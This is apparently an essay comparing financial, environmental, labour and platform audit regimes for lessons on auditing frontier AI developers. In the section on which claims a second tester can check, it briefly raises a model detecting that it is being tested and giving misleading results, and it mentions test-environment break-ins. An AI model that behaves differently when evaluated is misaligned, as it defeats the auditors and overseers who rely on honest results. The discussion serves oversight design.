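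Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The timetable supports their argument about publication and scope, though some developers may still get their first outside auditor under it a year before Illinois requires one. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for Congress to make the promise binding.

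### The routes compared

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which treats compliance audits and adequacy assessments differently.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, under rules still to come | Developer |
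| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the framework and the ban on misleading statements, among other duties | Compliance with the framework | Whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | Not specified |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report, with redactions open to challenge | Nothing required |
| What follows a bad result | Possible lawsuit and fines | Possible lawsuit and daily fines | A written response, possible compulsory repairs, and an emergency order if danger is imminent | Possible review by a board committee |

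Under each of these routes, the developer chooses who examines it. A federal licence would exclude unqualified firms, but the developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one. The Under Secretary's power to order a repeat assessment is the best protection against this, because a lenient verifier would know that its work might be checked. But the bill doesn't require repeat assessments, so the protection would depend on how often the Under Secretary ordered them.

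## Audited company accounts and sustainability reports

Companies have paid outside accountants to audit their accounts for well over a century, so researchers have had time to measure what these audits achieve. Companies usually choose the auditor themselves, as AI developers would under the American plans. The law requires all American companies with publicly traded shares or bonds to have an audit, which makes it hard to compare audited companies with unaudited ones in that group. The best evidence comes from private companies, which can often choose whether to be audited, and from legal changes that exempted some companies from a check.

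### What a financial auditor does

Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor checks whether the accounts follow shared rules, such as the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) in the United States. The auditor first decides how large an error has to be to count as material. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company with a pre-tax profit of $80 million, the auditor would look for errors that add up to about $4 million or more and give little attention to a single $20,000 mistake.

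The auditor then tests internal controls, the company's procedures for preventing and catching errors. A typical control requires one employee to approve an invoice and another to pay it. If the controls work, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions. The auditor also seeks evidence from outside the company, for example by asking banks to confirm how much money it holds.

Auditors check a sample of transactions, not all of them. Suppose a company has 50,000 invoices and the auditor picks 60 at random. If 5% of the invoices were wrong, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence that routine errors are uncommon.

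Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found six affected test runs among 141,006. An auditor who sampled 60 of those runs would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of finding any of the six. For this reason, financial auditors examine the largest and riskiest items separately, and an AI auditor would have to do the same.

At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. An auditor who can't give a clean opinion may object to particular items, reject the accounts as a whole, or decline to give any opinion for lack of evidence.

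### Cheaper loans for audited companies

Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, studied 26,005 yearly records from private American companies between 2001 and 2008. Nearly a quarter of the companies had an audit, and the rest used an accountant for something less thorough. The audited companies' interest rates were about 0.64 percentage points lower. On the average company's $3.6 million of debt, that would save roughly $23,000 a year before the cost of the audit.

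Minnis also found signs that the audited accounts were better, although lenders may simply have been reassured by the fact of an audit. Profits in audited accounts predicted the next year's cash flow more accurately. Most of the improvement was in accruals, the entries for money a company has earned or owes but that has not yet changed hands. Managers often have to estimate these, so there is more room for error or manipulation. The difference was mostly in smaller companies, which probably had less accounting expertise of their own.

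These companies chose whether to have an audit, so good management might explain both the audit and the cheap loan. Minnis tried to separate the effect of audits from that of management by using differences between states in how common audits were. That works only if whatever makes audits common in a state does not also affect interest rates there. He got similar results by matching audited companies with similar unaudited ones, but matching can't account for qualities missing from the data. Few companies changed their level of checking, so he could not follow the same company before and after its first audit.

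Minnis also cites research on the loan files of two banks that found a saving of 0.25 points, and an analysis of a Federal Reserve survey that found none. Minnis (2011), the published version of the study, still concludes that audited companies borrow at significantly lower interest rates. Audits seem likely to lower interest rates, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### British companies that could drop their audit

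In 2004 the United Kingdom began letting private companies with turnover below £5.6 million go without an audit. The previous limit was £1 million. Lennox and Pittman's *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011) studied companies that had a choice for the first time because of the change. Of the 5,139 small companies in the study, 3,440 kept their audit in the first year and 1,699 dropped it, according to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article Lennox wrote for Singapore's accountancy institute.

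Credit ratings rose for the companies that kept the audit and fell for those that dropped it, even after the researchers controlled for changes in the companies and the economy. The companies that kept it were audited in both years, so the audit can't explain why their ratings improved. Rating agencies probably took the choice to keep it as a sign of a trustworthy borrower. The fall in ratings for companies that dropped the audit is harder to interpret because they lost a check on their accounts and sent a bad signal at the same time.

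The companies that dropped the audit had paid £4,270 on average for their last compulsory one, compared with £5,680 for those that kept it. The gap remained after controls for size and audit firm, which suggests that the reluctant companies had bought as little auditing as they could. AI developers that hire an auditor only because Illinois requires it may do the same.

The ratings measure what agencies believed, so they don't establish that unaudited accounts became less accurate. They do support one argument against compulsory audits, that requiring them hides which companies would have volunteered. Readers can learn something about Anthropic from its decision to let METR review its risk reports, partly because other developers have not made the same choice. But Lennox also gives the main argument for compulsion, which is that outsiders benefit from an audit without paying for it, so companies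 left to themselves may buy too few. That argument is stronger for catastrophic AI risk, because most potential victims have no contract with the developer and can't charge it more for refusing an audit.

### American companies excused from a check on controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed American companies to report on their internal controls, and section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to check that report. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from the auditor's check, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). Managers of exempt companies still had to report on their controls.

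*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. According to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*, the researchers compared the growth of fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003. Some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls worked. Ge and colleagues estimate that these companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they didn't fix the problems, and that $935 million in market value declines was delayed because investors didn't know about them.

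Adding the two costs together would be misleading, because when a share price falls late, some investors pay too much but others sell at a good price. The operating loss alone is still almost twice the saving in fees. Every exempt company saved on fees, while the losses fell on shareholders of the few that misreported.

Since no auditor had examined the exempt companies' controls, the researchers had to infer which companies had hidden a weakness. Badly run companies may also perform poorly for reasons that an auditor would not have fixed. The saving also excludes staff time and software, which GAO said in 2025 were difficult to separate from other spending. The estimate is therefore suggestive, and the true balance could be less favourable to the audit. The study is still the most relevant of these to AI, because Illinois auditors will also have to assess a company's controls.

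### What the auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it treated as independent. The rules allowed this only if outsiders had put enough of their own money at risk, and in at least one partnership they had not. A month before the bankruptcy, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million.

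Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts every year. Andersen said Enron had withheld documents about one partnership, but Andersen knew about others and had advised on how to set them up. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for non-audit work. The Powers report (2002), commissioned by Enron's board, concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities.

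EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, did not obtain evidence that it could have obtained. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years.

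EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts after two Philippine banks said that documents about the company's cash were false, and Wirecard collapsed within days. The banks' evidence allowed the audit to expose the fraud, but years too late for most investors.

Wirecard's kind of fraud would be harder for an AI auditor to rule out than for a financial auditor, who can confirm a balance with the bank. Usually nobody outside an AI developer has matching records of its internal tests. An auditor who relied on written answers, as METR largely did at first, would be easier to deceive than one who copied test logs directly from the developer's systems, although a determined company could alter the logs too.

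### How often audits fall short

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors examine parts of selected audits and record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, if the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest results, from 780 audits by 143 firms.

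| Audit firms | Seriously deficient audits, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

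These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for looking risky (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, lists one corrected set of accounts from 312 inspected audits. Roughly 40 of those audits had a serious deficiency. However, companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, so the other accounts could still contain errors.

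*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that the improvement at the four largest firms is suspiciously steep. It puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the regulator became more lenient after the Trump administration replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps draft findings and the firms' challenges secret.

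EY told Ho and Flook that its rate fell from 28% to 5% because it invested $1 billion in technology and staff. Low rates also have a precedent, as Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* records a rate of 12% for the four firms in 2020. Other signs are less reassuring. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more faulty audits in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 PCAOB enforcement actions that year, 27% fewer than in 2024. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the improvement came from better audits and how much from more lenient inspections. The PCAOB's chairman says the board is studying the causes.

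Audits are worse in smaller, more specialised markets. PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). AI auditing would also begin as a small, specialised market, and it would have no inspectors.

### What supports a financial audit

Financial auditors work within a set of rules and institutions that AI auditors mostly lack.

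| Support | Company accounts | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules for the report | Accounting standards define the figures | Developers set their own risk thresholds and choose their tests |
| Rules for the audit | Detailed standards on evidence and records | Illinois refers to general auditing standards, which don't cover model safety |
| Penalties for bad auditors | Investors can sue, and regulators can fine or ban | None in the Illinois act; the July FRONTIER bill would let officials revoke licences but would block most lawsuits |
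| Inspection of auditors | The PCAOB inspects and publishes results | None; FRONTIER would let an official order repeat assessments |
| Limits on other work | US law bans many consulting services for audit clients and makes lead partners rotate | Illinois bans financial interests and result-dependent fees, but not consulting or long service |

Common rules for the report are the hardest of these to create, and the other supports depend on them. An inspector can fault a financial auditor for approving accounts that record a sale in the wrong year, because accounting rules specify when to record it. AI safety tests have no equivalent rules, so a court or inspector would struggle to decide whether an AI auditor had been careless or had made a reasonable judgement.

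Lawmakers could copy some of the other supports without waiting for better safety science. A ban on selling consulting to audit clients would work much the same way for AI. So would a rule the PCAOB uses to get audit firms to improve. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them. PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two old inspection reports under this rule in September. An AI regulator could similarly give auditors time to fix their methods and still let customers learn which auditors had not.

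Penalties are useful only if they are large enough to change how auditors behave. When Wirecard collapsed, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €4 million for a listed client, a tiny fraction of the missing cash. Andersen, by contrast, lost clients in 2002 as it faced prosecution for destroying Enron documents, and had all but disappeared by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

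An audit can probably help before all the supporting rules and oversight are in place. The PCAOB does not inspect audits of private companies like those Minnis studied, yet lenders still seemed to value those audits. The auditors did, however, have common accounting rules and professional licences, and they could be sued. Inspections appear to make audits more useful still. *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) describes research that used PCAOB inspections of foreign auditors to study the effect of more credible accounts. The research concluded that credibility helps companies raise money and invest more.

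### Softer figures and lighter checks

Sustainability reports cover emissions, water use, workplace injuries, conditions at suppliers and similar topics. They resemble AI risk reports more than company accounts do, because they rely more on estimates and on choices between methods, such as the two that gave Alphabet very different emissions totals. Auditors usually give only limited assurance on them.

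Limited assurance can be good value for ordinary accounts. *Assurance Level Choice, CPA Fees, and Financial Reporting Benefits* (Badertscher, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared private American companies that bought different levels of checking. Limited assurance brought 94% of the improvement in reporting quality associated with a full audit, and 77% of the reduction in borrowing costs. Fees roughly doubled with each higher level of checking. But the companies chose their own level, and Minnis found no significant benefit from limited assurance over having an accountant compile the figures without checking them.

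This result may not carry over to softer subjects such as AI safety testing. An accountant knows how profits, inventory and sales normally move together, and can spot an odd figure without tracing every transaction. Reviewers of AI safety tests have few such patterns. If a developer reports that a model failed 70% of questions about biological weapons, reviewers can't judge whether that figure is plausible without checking how hard the testers tried to get correct answers from the model.

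Studies of sustainability reports give weaker support. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies with outside assurance were more likely to correct figures from earlier reports. The assurers may have found the errors, but companies that hire assurers may also be more willing to admit mistakes. In an experiment by Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, readers placed more confidence in a report when a leading accounting firm gave reasonable assurance. The experiment measured readers' confidence, which can be high even when a report is inaccurate.

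### Europe keeps the lighter check

The European Union made limited assurance compulsory under its 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, and planned to consider requiring reasonable assurance later. The largest listed companies began reporting under the directive in 2025. That February, the European Commission proposed abandoning the move to reasonable assurance, mainly to spare companies the extra cost. In April, lawmakers gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years.

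The final changes, which EU governments approved in February 2026, kept limited assurance and dropped the plan for a deeper level. They also restricted the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. The Commission had estimated that even its original proposal, which had a lower turnover threshold, would exempt about 80% of the companies covered. This was a political decision about cost, made before anyone could compare the results of the two levels of assurance under the directive.

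The same changes gave the Commission until July 2027 to adopt a common EU standard for limited assurance. Companies have therefore had to hire assurers for several years under national rules and professional standards instead. Illinois developers will be in a similar position in 2028 unless someone writes a standard for AI safety audits first.

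## Pollution and factory audits: what changes when the auditor's incentives change

In nearly every audit market, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so researchers have little to compare that arrangement with. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a rare exception, a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 industrial plants and changed the auditors' incentives there. They then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

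### How Gujarat's audits worked

The High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

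Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some said a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300. Plants that kept the old system paid about $480 per audit on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

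### What the experiment changed

The study covered every eligible plant the researchers could identify around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 plants, and the other 233 got a new one with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Fixed pay from a central pool.** Auditors received about $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money, so the plants paid nothing.
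- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

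Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers did not use those results to judge or pay anyone.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, many auditors apparently wrote down airborne dust readings that would pass without attracting attention. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

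The gap was similar for other pollutants. The table combines eight air and water pollutants, and its results for the new system are calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeats | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

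A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, an understatement of 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, these figures imply that their detection rate, the share of violations they caught, was about 35% under the old system and 86% under the new one. About 34% of the readings that auditors passed were wrong under the old system, compared with 8% under the new one.

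Hiring better firms does not fully explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported plants as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The same comparison using the repeat measurements pointed the same way but was less certain, because it used far fewer readings.

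### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

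The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, and other plants a much weaker one.

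Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive". They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, partly because they had too few plants to test them separately. Testing every combination would have required up to 16 groups of about 30 plants each. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. An auditor who faced repeat measurements but still needed the plant's business next year would have a reason to stay lenient.

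The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government adopted only one part. For example, a common fund to pay AI auditors in Illinois might make them less lenient, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. It also doesn't prove that payment by the plants was the main cause of the bad audits, because the old system also lacked regular checks on the auditors' work.

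There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when a college had recently repeated one of their readings there, perhaps because they realised that someone could check those plants too.

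### Toxic releases without an outside audit

In the United States, companies report their own toxic emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that Congress created in 1986. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) reports that in the first five years the Environmental Protection Agency inspected more than 3,200 facilities and fined 683 for failing to report. Because these fines were for not filing, they gave companies little reason to file accurate figures, and no independent auditor had to approve the figures.

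Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors to find out whether such improvements were real. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as the companies had reported.

De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of the numbers in many large data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Reports on lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for them.

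Other research is more favourable to the companies. Currie and Schmieder cite an audit of plants with large changes in their reports, which found that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flooding fitted Benford's law, and took this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. But that test combined many chemicals, so the total could easily have hidden problems with one of them. The test also can't detect a uniform understatement. If every plant reported half its true emissions, the first digits would still fit Benford's law.

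Physical measurements can reveal errors of that kind. In 2023 the EPA made 20 industrial plants install temporary air monitors around their perimeters. Song (2025), reporting for ProPublica, compared the results with the levels the EPA had predicted from the plants' own estimates. In 36 of 37 comparisons the measured level was higher. At a Dow plant in Louisiana, the level of vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, was 156 times the prediction. The EPA told Song that it had not determined the cause of the discrepancy, part of which could come from the computer model the agency used to predict levels from emissions.

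A former EPA inspector told Song that he did not think companies were deliberately underestimating their emissions. Plants can estimate leaks with standard EPA figures for each type of equipment, and these figures are often based on few measurements. An auditor who checked only whether a plant had applied the figures correctly could have approved nearly all of these reports. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer followed its own test procedure without checking whether the procedure reveals what the model can do.

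Reports can also become more accurate without more auditing. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead reports improved significantly after a new EPA rule in 2001, even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. They suggest that companies had invested in meeting the rule's specific requirements and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. A detailed reporting form for AI developers might similarly improve their records before audits begin.

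### Who finds violations in factories

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and reported 6.5 violations per audit on average.

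| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more per audit |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
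| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, but the study was not an experiment. Nobody independently counted the violations, so a team that reported more may have been more thorough or more inclined to list minor faults.

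Whether the supplier paid made much less difference here than the whole reform did in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier had less chance to shop for a lenient auditor. If so, the power to choose the auditor may matter more than who pays. However, the two studies measured different things in different industries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

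The small effect of returning auditors is a reason not to expect too much from rotation. Gujarat already required plants to change audit firms after three years, and its audits were still unreliable. Rotation also has a drawback when a business is complicated, because each new auditor has to learn it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases an auditor should stay with a client for more than a year.

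Auditors reported fewer violations at each successive factory audit, about 2.8 fewer at the fourth than at the first. The factories may have improved or learned what to hide. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) treat it as an open question whether such monitoring raises labour standards, and identify conditions under which improvement is more likely.

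### Which AI claims a second tester can check

Gujarat's reform depended on cheap repeat measurements. The colleges could take the same reading with the same equipment a few days later and compare it with a known limit. Without the repeats, nobody could have identified the inaccurate auditors or paid the accurate ones more. Several claims in AI transparency reports are close enough to a smokestack reading for the same approach to work:

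- **A score on a fixed test.** A second tester can run the same version of the model on the same questions, with the same tools and number of attempts. Scores vary a little between runs, so the auditor has to allow for some difference.
- **Whether a safeguard is running.** A tester can send requests that a filter should block through a random sample of the company's channels, including any that only contractors use.
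- **How often a known attack gets past a safeguard.** A tester can repeat the attack and count the successes.
- **Whether a test environment is cut off from the internet.** A tester can try to connect from inside it, which could reveal configuration errors like those at Anthropic and Meta.
- **Whether training used more than 10^26 operations.** Repeating the training would cost far too much, but a second auditor can redo the calculation from data-centre records.

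Developers could still game these checks. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, which is why the colleges came unannounced. An AI developer could similarly give the auditor a better-protected version of its model, so the auditor should choose which version to test and when. A model that detected the test could also give both testers the same misleading results.

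Repeat checks are much less useful for a claim such as Anthropic's that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely. A second assessor can offer another opinion, but no accepted measurement can show which opinion is right. Paying auditors for agreeing with each other would give them a reason to guess what the others would say. Waiting wouldn't settle the question either. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so an auditor who had wrongly called the risk negligible would probably look right.

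METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models falls between these cases, because it is a number but depends heavily on the method. A regulator would have to prescribe the method before it could fairly pay auditors for accuracy.

For claims that rest on judgement, an AI regulator could test the auditors instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The regulator could give auditors a model with a planted flaw. Auditors who missed it would deserve less trust, although finding a planted flaw doesn't prove that an auditor would find a natural one.

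Random assignment and fixed pay do not require repeat measurements, so a regulator could use them even for judgements about catastrophic risk. They would remove one obvious reason for auditors to be lenient, but the Gujarat experiment provides no evidence that these two measures work on their own. There may also be too few AI auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a regulator choosing among three or four qualified AI auditors might find that most of them had already worked for the developer.

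Accurate audits would also have to lead to penalties that developers fear. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the Gujarat plants that filed audits had its electricity or water cut off at least once for breaking the rules. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue has much less to fear from the fines in Illinois.

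## Audit duties already tried on online platforms and hiring software

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish reports on their risks and content moderation, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), a much larger penalty than Illinois allows. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Both laws have been in force long enough for outsiders to compare what companies and auditors published with what regulators and researchers found.

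### How the platform audits work

The audit duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated because they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia are among them. Each service must assess and take measures to reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and effects on elections. It also has many narrower duties, such as keeping a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

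The platform chooses its auditor and is audited "at its own expense" (Google, 2025). The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Besides banning fees that depend on the audit's result, they prohibit the auditor from selling the platform other services on the audited subjects in the year before or after the audit. They also bar any firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

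The Commission set rules for audit methods in October 2023. Auditors must seek reasonable assurance, the deeper of the two usual levels, and rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. When a rating isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the platform has a month to say what it will do in response or justify doing nothing.

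EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited the social network X.

### Three rounds of verdicts

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

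| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Ratings of single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Ratings of single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Ratings of single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

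Readers learn very little from the overall opinions, because a platform that sent some emails late gets the same negative opinion as one that ignored serious risks to children. The ratings of individual duties are more informative, and they improved in the second year. But these percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so some of the fall in negative ratings could come from auditors who declined to judge.

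Auditors also treated similar situations differently. In 2025, X received no negative rating on any individual duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of X's practices. Facebook and Instagram were also under several investigations, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

The third round was still coming out in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that such checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had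 kept its policy after the first negative rating, which shows that an audit alone can do little to force a company to change.

### What X's auditor said and what the Commission found

On December 5, 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X for three breaches. X's directors have said the company intends to challenge the decision in court, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*. FTI had rated X on all three duties in August 2024, so the case offers a rare chance to compare an auditor's ratings with the findings of a later official investigation.

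The clearest contrast concerns the advertising archive, which the act requires to be reliable, searchable and open to automated queries from outsiders through a programming interface (API). In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI concluded that X complied with the duty to provide the archive, although it thought the search tool might be impractical for users. It rated X positive with comments on that duty and fully positive on whether the archive contained the required information.

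The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion on both points. The archive gave a link to each advertisement instead of its content, and the link could stop working if the advertiser deleted the post. A researcher searched the archive for 250 randomly chosen advertisements that users in France had seen and found only 58% of them. The Commission's staff also tried the API repeatedly and got an error message.

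FTI had also received an error message, and deep in its report it recorded that it had not managed to test the API successfully. X told the Commission that a bug had caused the Commission's failed attempts and that it fixed the bug on July 13, 2024, almost 11 months into the audit period. FTI had evidence that a required feature did not work and still passed X on the duty.

X cited the favourable audit in its defence. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit's outcome "at face-value" and used FTI's failed API test as further evidence against X. It also quoted FTI's complaint that the average user would find the search results too hard to handle. The details in the audit report were more useful than the rating. If an AI auditor published only a conclusion, readers could not notice this kind of mistake.

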